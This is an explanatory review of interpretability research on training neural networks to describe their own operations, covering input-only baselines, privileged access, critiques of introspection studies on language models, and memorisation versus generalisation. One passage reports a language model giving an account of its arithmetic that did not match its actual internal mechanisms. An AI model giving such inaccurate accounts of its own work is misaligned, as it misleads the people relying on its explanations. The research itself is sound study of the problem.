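# Training a neural network to describe its own operations

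## What a self-description task is and what it is meant to show

A self-description task trains a neural network to solve problems and to report which operation it uses to get each answer. An operation is what the network does to its input, such as adding two numbers. The task is meant to show whether the network represents its own operations or only carries them out. This question belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do.

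Programs that explain themselves are older than modern neural networks. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had an explanation system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that rule-based systems like this can display the rule they have executed. A neural network has no such rule to display, because training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the answers are right, and whatever rule the network follows is encoded in those numbers. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can explain an answer in fluent prose, but its explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

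### A network that adds or multiplies

The basic parts of a self-description task are easiest to see in a network small enough to check completely. One example is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only four layers. It reads three symbols, [a, b, =], where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 96, and outputs one number in the same range. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. For example, 12 + 90 is 102, so the answer is 5.

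The input contains no plus or times sign. The correct operation is addition if a is even and multiplication if a is odd. The pair 12 and 90 gives 5, while 13 and 90 gives 6, because 13 × 90 is 1,170, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible problems. An experimenter can train the network on 80 per cent of them and hold back the other 1,882 to test whether it has learned something more general than a list of answers.

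Inside, the network turns each symbol into a vector of 64 numbers. These numbers, and all the others that the network computes from them on the way to an answer, are its activations. They change with every problem, whereas the weights, which training sets, stay the same from one problem to the next. Each layer then does two things. An attention step carries information between positions, for instance from a and b to the "=" sign, and a small sub-network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; both add to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the vectors after layer ℓ as

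$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ stands for the vectors just after the attention step. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer it equals the original vectors plus everything that any layer has added, so an early layer can leave a result there for a later one to pick up. If the first layer works out that a is even, the residual stream is where that result will travel.

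The output head comes last. It takes the 64 numbers at the "=" position, forms a weighted sum of them for each possible answer, and the highest sum wins. A self-description task adds a second output of the same kind, the report head, which turns the same 64 numbers into just two scores, one for "adding" and one for "multiplying". That is 130 adjustable numbers in all, 64 weights and a constant for each score. Training then penalises errors of both kinds:

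$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{report}}$$

To compute the second term, the experimenter needs a true description of each case, the label against which to score the report. Here that costs nothing, because the experimenter wrote the rule. (A language model can give its report in words, and then the true description is usually much harder to come by.)

A report head is similar to a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Researchers fit a probe after the network is trained, without changing the network's weights. The report head learns together with the network, so correcting its errors also changes the layers beneath it.

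### Three claims

Suppose the trained network answers nearly all of the 1,882 unseen problems correctly, and its report head names the right operation nearly every time. It is tempting to say that the network knows what it is doing. That sentence runs together three claims:

1. The network applies a rule.
2. The rule can be read from the network's activations.
3. The network represents the rule as something it is doing.

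A calculator can carry out an operation without having an internal signal for which operation it is, or any view of its own workings. A machine that can only add follows the rule of addition flawlessly because the rule is its wiring. Someone measuring its voltages will find digits and carries, but no voltage that means "adding", since the machine never does anything else. If it can also multiply, some wire must carry one voltage for adding and another for multiplying, to send the digits to the right circuit, and an engineer can read that wire. The calculator still contains nothing about itself, because the wire only switches a circuit. If someone soldered a lamp labelled "multiplying" to the wire, the lamp would be right every time, which is all that training requires of a report head, but nobody would credit the calculator with a view of its own workings.

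Each claim needs its own evidence. Correct answers on unseen problems support the claim that the network applies a rule, or at least that it computes the same function as someone who follows the rule. Reading the rule from the activations takes a probe, and a probe can succeed too easily. The vector for a has 64 entries and a takes only 97 values, so a linear classifier can separate almost any division of those values into two groups, even an arbitrary one. It therefore helps to compare the probe's score with its score on a control task, as Barez and colleagues advise. They stress that even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene by deliberately changing the activations and seeing what changes downstream.

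The claim about representation is the hard one because it requires a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents something about another internal state, and not about the numbers a and b. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain the idea in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by comparison with programming. Most programs only compute with what they have stored. A "reflective" program can also look up a description of what it has stored and use that description to determine what it does next. Every transformer uses its hidden states in the ordinary way, and a task whose labels happen to come from hidden states need not involve anything more. Their example is sentiment analysis, where a model that labels a film review as positive is reading out a hidden state, and no one calls that introspection. Changing the label from "positive" to "adding" does not obviously change the kind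 of process.

A more accurate report will not settle whether a network monitors itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passes a threshold. Such a rule could be reliable, and its output would depend on the internal state, yet nothing in it monitors the state as such. They argue that distinguishing this from self-monitoring requires experiments in which the two accounts predict different results and, ultimately, evidence about the network's internal organisation.

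How much to demand depends partly on what introspection is, and philosophers disagree about that. On some accounts, a mind scans or forms beliefs about its own states, so self-knowledge requires representations of representations. On others, people know their own minds by the same inference they use on each other, or by looking outward, as when I check whether it is raining to find out whether I believe it is. A network that worked out "a is even, so the operation must be addition" would do fairly well by the inferential standard. The third claim above is of the more demanding kind, which is the kind Singh and colleagues criticize.

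Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, train language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons, a single unit inside an MLP, through an added linear head. They concede that this is a direct translation of the state, and that one could argue it is simply a "probe". For a second-order task, they suggest having the model use what it reads, for example to compare the importance of two features or to change its behaviour according to how active one of them is. That seems the right direction, but an effect on behaviour would not be enough by itself, since a wire in a calculator also affects what the calculator does.

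### Where the proposal comes from

The immediate source is a July 2026 post about small networks like the one above. It is informal work by one author, who shared the code and logs, and it deserves no more weight than a careful hobby experiment. The author was responding to a finding by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about a small part of a language model's activations whose contents the model can put into words, and wanted to know what such a report amounts to in a network where one can inspect every direction in the activations.

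The post considered three ideas about the network's report. The author found no support for the first, that the report interrupts automatic processing when problems get harder. The author did find support, in these small networks, for the second, that having to name a rule makes the network form a separate, readable trace of it. The third was self-modelling, the idea that once a network has accumulated enough internal distinctions, it begins to describe its own states as well as its input data. The author did not test this idea because a test needs a network that describes its own operation and has many operations to describe.

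The proposal for a self-description task starts from two gaps in the running example. First, "adding" is the correct report exactly when a is even, so the report head can score perfectly by tracking a property of the input, and the labels can't distinguish this from tracking the computation. Second, with only two operations, there is very little to model. The author did see the report and the computation differ under intervention, and took this as a hint of a rudimentary self-model, but a report head that tracks something unrelated to the answer would behave the same way.

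### Explaining language models, and privileged access

Parallel research on language models has gone considerably further. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) address the problem that a model's explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to what produced the answer. They run established interpretability methods on a target model, the model to be described, and use the results as true descriptions to train an explainer model, which may start as a copy of the target. The explainer learns to answer three kinds of question: what kinds of input activate a given internal feature, how changing the activations at a particular place would change the output, and whether removing part of the input would change the answer.

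Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, illustrates the practical motive for self-description with a language model that diagnoses acid reflux. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis should be able to ask the model what led to it, in ordinary language and without specialist tools, and get an answer that matches the model's internals. If a patient's suggestion influenced the diagnosis, the explanation should mention it.

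Why have a model describe itself, though, when another model could do the describing? The usual answer is privileged access: a model's ability to describe itself better than another model can with the same data and computation. Write $A(E, T)$ for the accuracy with which explainer E describes target T after a fixed amount of training. A model M has privileged access, for a given kind of description, if

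$$A(M, M) > A(M', M)$$

for other models M′ with equal resources. Li adds that M′ must have access to M's inputs and outputs, so that M earns no credit for re-running itself and watching what comes out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test, which trains one copy of a model on data about itself and a second, different model on identical data, then compares the two. Evidence from such tests is mixed so far.

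Singh and colleagues use "privileged access" more loosely. They count access as privileged when the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and they allow that a model that simulates its own run may qualify. Li's definition is meant to exclude this case. The meaning of a claim that a model "has privileged access" therefore depends on whether the model was compared with a classifier that sees only the input or with another model that had the same training. The add-or-multiply network lacks privileged access under either definition, because anyone who can see *a* can tell which operation the network should perform. Singh and colleagues hold that privileged access, under either definition, is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense.

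The answer matters to the two lines of work for different reasons. A doctor can use a language model's accurate explanation even if the model is no more reflective than the lamp on the calculator, so the language-model programme could achieve its aim without settling the third claim. A four-layer network's report that it is adding has no practical use, but an experimenter can check every such report against what the network actually did, which is rarely possible in a large model. This lets the experimenter study the question of representation directly.

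### The order of the work

An experimenter first has to frame the question so that the right label fits the operation better than it fits the input, because later measurement can't fix a label that fits both equally well. The next step is to choose many operations, of kinds that can't simply be looked up from a and b. To get true descriptions of them, the experimenter either builds networks whose operations are known from their construction or measures what a trained network does. Either way, the descriptions have to be checked, since a report head will learn wrong labels as readily as right ones. The experimenter then trains the report, holding out some operations that the network performs but is never trained to describe. Finally, the experimenter tests the report on those held-out operations and intervenes on the activations to see whether the report follows the computation.

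## Telling a description of an operation from a description of the input

### A report that needs no arithmetic

In the add-or-multiply network, the correct report depends only on whether a is even, so the network could give it without doing any arithmetic. A network trained from scratch on L_report alone, without the answer term in the loss, can still learn to "report" its operation perfectly, even though it never has to add or multiply.

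A table of 97 rows, one for each value of a, predicts the report as well as the report head does, without using the network. The table is the simplest input-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the report from the input without access to the network's internals. When such a baseline matches the report head, the head's accuracy is no evidence that it reads anything about the operation.

A harder rule doesn't help. Suppose the network adds when a is a square modulo 97, meaning that some whole number multiplied by itself leaves remainder a when divided by 97. This is hard to see at a glance, and the network may need several steps to work it out, but the table still has 97 rows.

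The baseline needs the input in a usable form. A linear classifier that receives a as a single number can only draw a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 96, so it predicts parity little better than chance. The same classifier is perfect if it receives 97 separate on–off inputs, one for each value of a. A baseline may therefore fail just because it is weak, and an experimenter who wants to rely on its failure needs a reason why every baseline must fail.

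### What the label has to depend on

The difficulty goes well beyond parity. With any random sampling switched off, a network is deterministic: the same input and the same weights always produce the same activations. Call the input x and the weights θ. Together they settle everything about how the network processes x, including which operation it applies, so they also settle the correct report:

$$R = f(x, \theta)$$

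Here f is whatever procedure turns an input x and a set of weights θ into a true description R. In a single trained network θ is fixed, so R depends only on x. A flexible classifier with enough labelled examples can therefore learn to predict R from x, even if the experimenter found the labels deep inside the network. For the add-or-multiply network, the classifier needs at most 9,409 examples, one for each possible problem.

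A language model has far too many possible inputs to list in a table, so it matters how much data and computation the outsider has. At the extreme, the outsider's classifier could be a copy of the model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by counting a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. This standard is workable, but experimenters have to compare the network with particular outside classifiers, and someone may later build better ones.

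The alternative is to arrange for R to vary with θ even when x stays the same. More exactly, let S be the set of labelled reports available for training. There must be at least two sets of weights, both consistent with S, for which the correct report on the same x differs. An outsider who has only x and S can then do no better, on average, than to pick the likeliest report for each input, which gives an accuracy of

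$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_r P(R = r \mid x, S)\right]$$

where the probability P reflects the random choices that the experimenter built into the network's task. In the parity task S gives the rule away and the ceiling is 1. If eight reports remain equally likely for every input, the ceiling is 1/8.

The labels in S matter as much as the weights. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 networks and swaps the rule in half of them, so that they add when a is odd instead of even. Parity no longer predicts the operation across the whole collection. But if each network has its own report head, trained on that network's labels, the head can learn that network's rule and still predict the operation from parity.

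The experimenter can keep S from revealing the answer in several ways. One is to train a single explainer on many networks and test it on a network for which it had no labels. Another is to intervene in mid-computation so that the network multiplies although a is still even. The formula then becomes R = f(x, θ, u), where u is the change. A third is to let the network use an operation in the main task but never supervise the description of that operation.

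In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) vary the weights by comparing existing language models. They train linear probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which can differ between models given the same question. The probes use either that model's own hidden states or another model's. The researchers treat a hidden state as having a public part, with features of the question that any model could extract, and a private part, such as whether this model retrieved the fact.

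On ordinary test sets, probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's states. But the models agreed on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones, so one model's success predicted another's well. On the questions where two models disagreed, probes on a model's own states did about 5 per cent better for facts and no better for mathematics. If a probe on another model's states has learned to predict that other model's success, it will be wrong on these questions, which may inflate the gap. But selecting questions in the same way produced no gap in mathematics, so the selection can't be the whole explanation.

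Even when the input does not reveal the label, a network can base its report on something other than its internals, such as the text it has written. A language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, does not appear in the prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes how Song's group asked models to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. The models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model given the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

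### An illustration with arbitrary keys

The following hypothetical design meets the condition in a small network. The experimenter adds a symbol to the front of each problem, so that the input is [k, a, b, =]. The symbol k is a key, and there are 200 keys, none of which means anything in itself. There are eight operations, all modulo 97:

- a + b
- a − b
- ab
- a² + b
- a + b²
- 2a + b
- a + 2b
- a² + b²

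The experimenter rolls a fair eight-sided die for each key to decide which arithmetic operation it stands for. The network trains on the main task with all 200 keys, so it has to learn the operation for each one. The report head gets labels for 160 of the keys and never for the other 40.

An input-only baseline can memorise the 160 labelled keys and get every one right. On the other 40 its expected accuracy is 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent, because 160 rolls of a fair die carry no information about 40 more. A larger or cleverer baseline does no better. (If the experimenter had instead dealt exactly 25 keys to each operation, an outsider could gain a little by counting which operations came up short among the 160.)

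The report head has no label for these 40 keys either. But the network's state at the "=" position may be similar whenever it multiplies, whichever key specified multiplication. If so, what the head learned from labelled keys carries over to unlabelled ones. Correct reports on the 40 keys would mean that the head uses something the network learned by doing the main task. The labelled keys will almost certainly cover all eight operations, so the head has a name for each. An operation that no labelled key uses would be a harder test.

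The 40 unlabelled keys give 376,360 different problems, but the effective sample size is only 40, because every problem with the same key has the same operation. Someone guessing at random would get 5 keys right on average, and 10 or more about 2 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 25 per cent in one run is therefore weak evidence, and the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with new rolls of the die.

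The baseline must also receive the keys as bare symbols, not as the vectors that the trained network stores for them, because those vectors are part of θ. Training on the main task may move the vectors of all the "multiply" keys closer together. A classifier that reads these vectors could then sort the unlabelled keys correctly, but it would no longer be an input-only baseline.

An outsider who can query the network is in a much better position. They can take an unlabelled key, enter a = 5 and b = 7, and look at the answer. The eight operations, in the order listed, give 12, 95, 35, 32, 54, 17, 19 and 74, all different, so a single query identifies the operation unless the network makes a mistake, and a second query guards against that. This takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic, which is roughly as much computation as the network's own report takes, so the report would have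 no clear advantage by the standard of Song and colleagues. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction about a study that trained random decision weights into language models. They say the weights are hidden from an observer confined to one conversation, but not from one who can sample the model's choices.

The network could use the outsider's method too. Its last layers may hold a, b and the answer together, and the report head could infer "multiplying" from 5, 7 and 35. Unlabelled keys can't rule this out, which is one reason the experimenter also needs interventions.

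### Labels that come from hidden states

The parity problem also appears in language-model research, in a less obvious form. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their own brain activity by watching a live readout of it. They ran short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts through a model. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream at one layer and labeled the sentence 0 or 1 according to where the average lay along a chosen direction. The model then received a series of labeled sentences in its prompt and had to label a new one, with no change to its weights.

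Accuracy rose with the number of examples. The models did best on the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences, which the researchers had found with a logistic regression probe. They did worse, but still better than chance, on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Most of these had no clear meaning, so success on them looked like better evidence that the models were monitoring activations and not just judging morality.

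Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate label. A typical prompt states falsely that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. The model reasons before it answers, and the researchers measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" each figure in its hidden states along the way. To do this they insert a hidden state into a second run of the model, on a neutral sentence, and check whether the name turns up in the text that follows. The name's "belief dominance" is the share of layers and steps at which it does:

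$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here g is the text the model generates, |g| is the number of steps in g, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the name for b appears and 0 otherwise. The researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high, gave the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict the level for new questions. On factual questions it was right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the quantity, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

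Both labels come from hidden states, but because the model is fixed, they are still functions of the input. In a re-analysis first posted in May 2026, Singh and colleagues measured how simple those functions are. To predict belief dominance, they trained linear classifiers on layer-0 vectors, the ones a model assigns to words before any layer has processed them. Each classifier received only the vectors for two names, either the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome") or the true answer and the false one ("Paris" and "Rome"), with nothing to indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. The table gives accuracies on test sets with equal numbers of low, middle and high cases.

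| Model, and whose dominance it predicts | Model, from examples in its prompt | Classifier: subject and false answer | Classifier: true and false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The classifiers score higher in every row, but they had about 450 examples to learn from and the models had 30, so the table can't show that the models make worse use of the input. It does show that two names carry enough information to account for the models' scores, which is enough to support the objection. Singh and colleagues suspect that the useful cue is something as simple as how often each name occurs in text.

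Training produces the layer-0 vectors, so these classifiers have access to a little of θ. But a word's layer-0 vector is the same in every sentence, so it can't contain anything about how the model handled the false claim.

For the moral and immoral sentences, the classifiers and the models had comparable numbers of examples. Layer-0 classifiers predicted the labels based on the first principal component at least as well as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models did, and results for other components were similar. For the moral direction, Singh and colleagues used a different control, shuffling the moral labels before fitting the probe to produce an arbitrary direction. A model that could read its position along that direction could still label every sentence correctly, but the meaning of the sentence would no longer help. Accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more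 common label.

A few hundred examples may be too few to pick out an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so at a reviewer's suggestion Singh and colleagues repeated the test on a Qwen model whose prompt can hold enough examples. Accuracy was again low. A model might still have some access to its activations but be unable to learn from examples which direction the experimenter means. The re-analysis therefore removes the evidence for access but does not prove that models lack it, and the researchers accept that some other version of the task might require privileged access.

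Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their models only match patterns in the text. They injected a hidden state that encodes the false answer and left the text unchanged. On factual questions, the share of cases in which Gemma predicted "high" dominance for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent. The injection seems to be the intervention u in the formula, with x held constant, but according to the re-analysis, if the model estimates dominance from the names, an injected "New York" will shift its estimate much as the words "New York" would. An intervention is informative only if it changes the operation without also changing the network's internal copy of the input, from which the network could infer the report.

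Aoki and colleagues raise a similar objection to another of the neurofeedback experiments, in which models had to move their activations towards a given label. A model can do this by writing a sentence that fits the label, such as a kind one. In the redesigned experiment, the model must write the same fixed sentence on each of 50 turns while maximising a score from a probe on its activations. It cannot tell from the prompt or its output what the score measures. Across four models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent. On sentences about sentiment, the probe's reading rose over the turns even when the scores were random, so without that comparison researchers could easily have mistaken the rise for the model controlling its activations.

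Neither criticised group appears to have published a reply as of early October 2026, but Steinmetz Yalon and a co-author, Mor Geva, shared their data for the re-analysis and answered questions about their methods. Ji-An and colleagues also concede part of the point in the original neurofeedback paper, where they say they do not claim to reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which refers to metacognitive monitoring.

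### What a report can be about

Reports that beat every input-only baseline can still describe quite different things. The table orders reports by what they describe, from the input to how the network works.

| What the report describes | Example from an arithmetic network | What an outsider needs to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| An input feature | a is even | The input |
| The weight given to a feature | a counts twice as much as b | A set of the network's answers |
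| The effect of an intervention | Switching off this neuron changes the answer to 12 | The means to make the change and run the network again |
| The function computed | a + b modulo 97 | A few answers and a list of candidate functions |
| The algorithm used | The answer comes from a stored table of sums | Access to the network's internals |

The two re-analysed studies were meant to test reports about internal states, but reports about an input feature would explain most of their results. The key design tests reports about the function the network computes. Li and colleagues trained explainer models to predict how a change in activations would alter an output, so these models report the effect of an intervention.

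The largest step is from describing the function a network computes to describing the algorithm it uses. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues define introspection as the computation of operators over a model's policy and its parameters. The policy is what the model does with each input, and anyone who can query the model can study it. The parameters are the model's weights. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function by different algorithms, and then no one can tell them apart by querying them.

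A report can therefore be right about the function and wrong about the algorithm. Ji-An and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The model gave the right answer, which the researchers traced to several internal mechanisms, including one that becomes active when a sum is near 92. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described intermediate steps that did not match those mechanisms.

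## Why the network needs many different operations

The design with arbitrary keys has only eight operations, so the report head can learn the name for each internal state separately, without having to use anything the operations have in common.

A larger set of operations could help in several ways. The network can't so easily memorise a name for each one, and the experimenter can keep many operations out of the report's training and test the report on them. The network may also use one shared code for all its operations because that is more efficient, which would give the report something general to read. Finally, the report is less likely to be right by chance. This last benefit follows from arithmetic, but the other three depend on what networks do in practice, and the evidence on that is uneven.

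A convenient family for working this out is

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}$$

Here x and y are the inputs, while a and b are fixed whole numbers from 0 to 28 that define the operation. (In the add-or-multiply network, a and b were the inputs.) For instance, the operation 3x + 5y turns x = 2 and y = 4 into 26. With 29 choices for a and 29 for b, there are 841 operations. They are all different functions, because the input (1, 0) gives a and the input (0, 1) gives b. An experimenter who holds out 20 per cent of them can train the report on 673 operations and test it on the other 168.

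### Guessing, and guessing by elimination

For comparison, if a and b are each 1 or 2, there are four operations: x + y, 2x + y, x + 2y and 2x + 2y. The smallest possible test holds out one of them.

| | Four operations | 841 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Information in one name | 2 bits | 9.7 bits |
| Operations held out | 1 | 168 |
| A blind guess is right | 1 time in 4 | 1 time in 841 |
| A guess among the held-out names is right | Always | 1 time in 168 |

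If the held-out operation is 2x + 2y, a head that has learned the other three names can give the one remaining name to an unfamiliar state. It will be right every time without reading anything specific to 2x + 2y. In the larger family, guessing blindly at all 168 held-out operations gets 0.2 right on average, and three or more about 0.1 per cent of the time. Guessing only among the held-out names gets 1 right on average, and five or more about 0.4 per cent of the time.

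Ordinary training discourages elimination because every example lowers the scores of all names except the correct one, so a name that is never correct ends up with a low score. Elimination returns if the experimenter tries to make the test fairer by letting the head choose only among the held-out names.

A report can also be half right. If the head identifies a perfectly but picks b at random, it names the whole operation correctly 1 time in 29, or 3.4 per cent. If it can also exclude the operations used in training, that rises to about 17 per cent, because only about six candidates remain for each value of a. A head that cannot detect b could therefore score more than 140 times the blind-guess rate, so the experimenter should score a and b separately as well as together.

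### How long a list a network can memorise

The network has room to memorise a table of 841 names, although the table is supposed to become too long for that. The table holds about 8,200 bits, roughly one kilobyte, while a four-layer transformer that uses vectors of 64 numbers has around 200,000 weights. Experiments are needed to show whether the network would rely on a memorised table. The best evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a network receives worked examples of a task in its prompt and must solve a new case without any change to its weights.

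Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers x and a target y, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus some noise. The researchers drew M tasks at random, trained a network on those alone, and tested it on fresh ones. They compared its predictions with two ideal strategies. One keeps a list of the M training tasks and averages them, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

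$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other strategy, ridge regression, works out w afresh from the examples and needs no list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the list, doing well on tasks from training and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Adding training data without adding tasks made the network more like the list when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra data made it more like ridge regression, even though the list would have given a lower training error.

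The threshold depends on the network. For a smaller transformer it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or widening its vectors raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. A network with more room to memorise seems to need more variety before it stops relying on memory. By the standard of these regression networks, 841 tasks would be far too few.

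Modular arithmetic needs fewer training operations. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) used exactly the family z = ax + by modulo 29. Each prompt contains up to 32 examples of x, y and z, but never a or b. A six-layer transformer began to solve new operations when it was trained on about 256 of the 841 in the family. The researchers' interpretation is that with fewer operations the network matched the examples to an operation on a memorised list, and with more it computed the answer from the examples. Above 256, its accuracy on the training operations fell as its accuracy on new ones rose. At 256 operations the new ability appeared and then faded as training continued, but with more operations it lasted. A larger modulus also required more training operations.

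The 673 training operations in the example are well above 256, at least for a network like theirs. But the number of operations alone did not make training work, and in early attempts the error plateaued indefinitely. The researchers got past this by choosing training operations in groups of four that share values of a and b the way the corners of a rectangle share coordinates, and by giving every operation the same inputs and an equal share of each batch. A follow-up on the same family, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), uses the same kind of structured sampling.

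Later work suggests that crossing the threshold may not permanently settle whether a network memorises or generalises. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, past the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general solution. In its experiments, the network also kept approaching the memorised solution, and its position relative to the two solutions shifted towards memorisation, so a long enough run might undo the generalisation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures memorisation one task at a time and finds that, across a range of task numbers, the fraction of memorised tasks rises along an S-shaped curve during training. However, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition from memorising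 to generalising also occurs when the training tasks are unevenly spread, and does not depend on which tasks the researchers use for testing.

Experimenters therefore can't tell from the size of the set whether a network has stopped memorising. It is safer to test it on held-out operations at several points in training.

The experiments by Raventós et al. and He et al. show generalisation in performing tasks, but neither group trained a network to describe a task. A network may compute 7x + 12y correctly from examples and have no output that could state the coefficients 7 or 12.

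The network may not even compute those two numbers. He et al. identified two methods in their networks, which can be illustrated with the function 3x + 5y. If (1, 2) gives 13 in one example, then (2, 4) must give twice as much, 26. The researchers call this ratio matching, and it works only when the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. The second method, modular regression, combines several examples. If (2, 1) gives 11 in another example, then (3, 3), the sum of the two inputs, must give 13 + 11 = 24. The two-layer networks mostly stayed with ratio matching, while the four-layer networks switched to combining examples once they had enough of them. Neither method calculates 3 or 5. A report of "a = 3, b = 5" would correctly describe the function such a network computes, but not how the network computes it.

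### Names for operations the head has never named

Suppose the report head has 841 separate outputs, one for each operation. For the 168 held-out operations, training only pushes the scores down. Even if the network has a clear internal signal for a held-out operation such as 7x + 12y, the head never learns to connect that signal with the operation's name. The head will therefore fail on these operations, and we can't infer anything about the network from that failure.

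Building the description from reusable parts avoids this problem. One output chooses among 29 values of a, and another chooses among 29 values of b. The head can learn "a = 7" from 7x + 3y and "b = 12" from 20x + 12y, then combine them to describe 7x + 12y, an operation it was never trained to describe.

Every part has to turn up somewhere in training. If the experimenter picks n training operations at random, the probability that a particular value of a never occurs is at most $e^{-n/29}$, and there are 58 values of a and b to cover. The probability of missing any of them is therefore at most

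$$58\,e^{-n/29}$$

which falls below 1 per cent at n = 252. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, turn similar reasoning into a general theorem. If a task consists of T steps with D choices at each, there are $D^T$ tasks, but about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks are enough for a suitable learner to identify a new one with 98 per cent probability. With D = 29 and T = 2 this also gives 252. The agreement with the 256 operations in the experiment by He and colleagues is probably a coincidence, because the theorem assumes an idealised learner that sees the result of every step, and their transformers saw only final answers.

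Coverage makes it possible to describe an operation from its parts, but the network's activations may not be organised so that those parts carry over to new operations. The closest experiment is in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, where Riveland and Pouget (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process their input one time step after another, on simple tasks of the kind psychologists give to people and animals. In one task, two stimuli appear in different directions and the network must respond towards the stronger, while in another it must respond towards the weaker. They trained networks on 45 of the 50 tasks and tested their first attempts at the remaining five.

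In one comparison without language, some networks received an arbitrary, unrelated code for each task and averaged 39 per cent on new tasks. (They scored above zero because all the tasks share some rules, such as waiting for a cue before responding.) Other networks received codes built from ten reusable parts, such as "respond to the weaker" or "attend to the first channel", and averaged 88 per cent. When the experimenters held out several tasks of the same family at once, the score with reusable parts fell to 72 per cent. The best networks that followed written instructions, which a pretrained language model converted into 64 numbers, scored 83 per cent in the ordinary test.

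The networks' activations were consistent with these scores. On a held-out task that called for the weaker stimulus in the first channel, networks with reusable codes scored 92 per cent. The change in their activations from "stronger" to "weaker" had a consistent direction across tasks. An instructed network that lacked this direction scored 6 per cent.

Riveland and Pouget then trained a second network to read the activity of the first and write out the instruction that had produced it. For the test, they withheld the instruction from the first network and froze all the weights. They used feedback on the first network's errors to adjust only the 64 numbers that normally carry the instruction, until it performed the task well. The second network then wrote an instruction from the resulting activity, and they gave this instruction to a partner network to follow.

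| Who had trained on the task | Partner trained on all tasks | Partner never trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Performing network and writing network | 93% | 78% |
| Writing network only | 82% | 73% |
| Neither | 71% | 63% |

When both networks had trained on every task, 53 per cent of the instructions had wording that did not occur in training. Copying the 64 numbers straight into the partner worked much less well, at 31 per cent for a partner trained on all tasks and 28 per cent for a partner that was not. The partner's weights were different, so the same numbers had a different effect.

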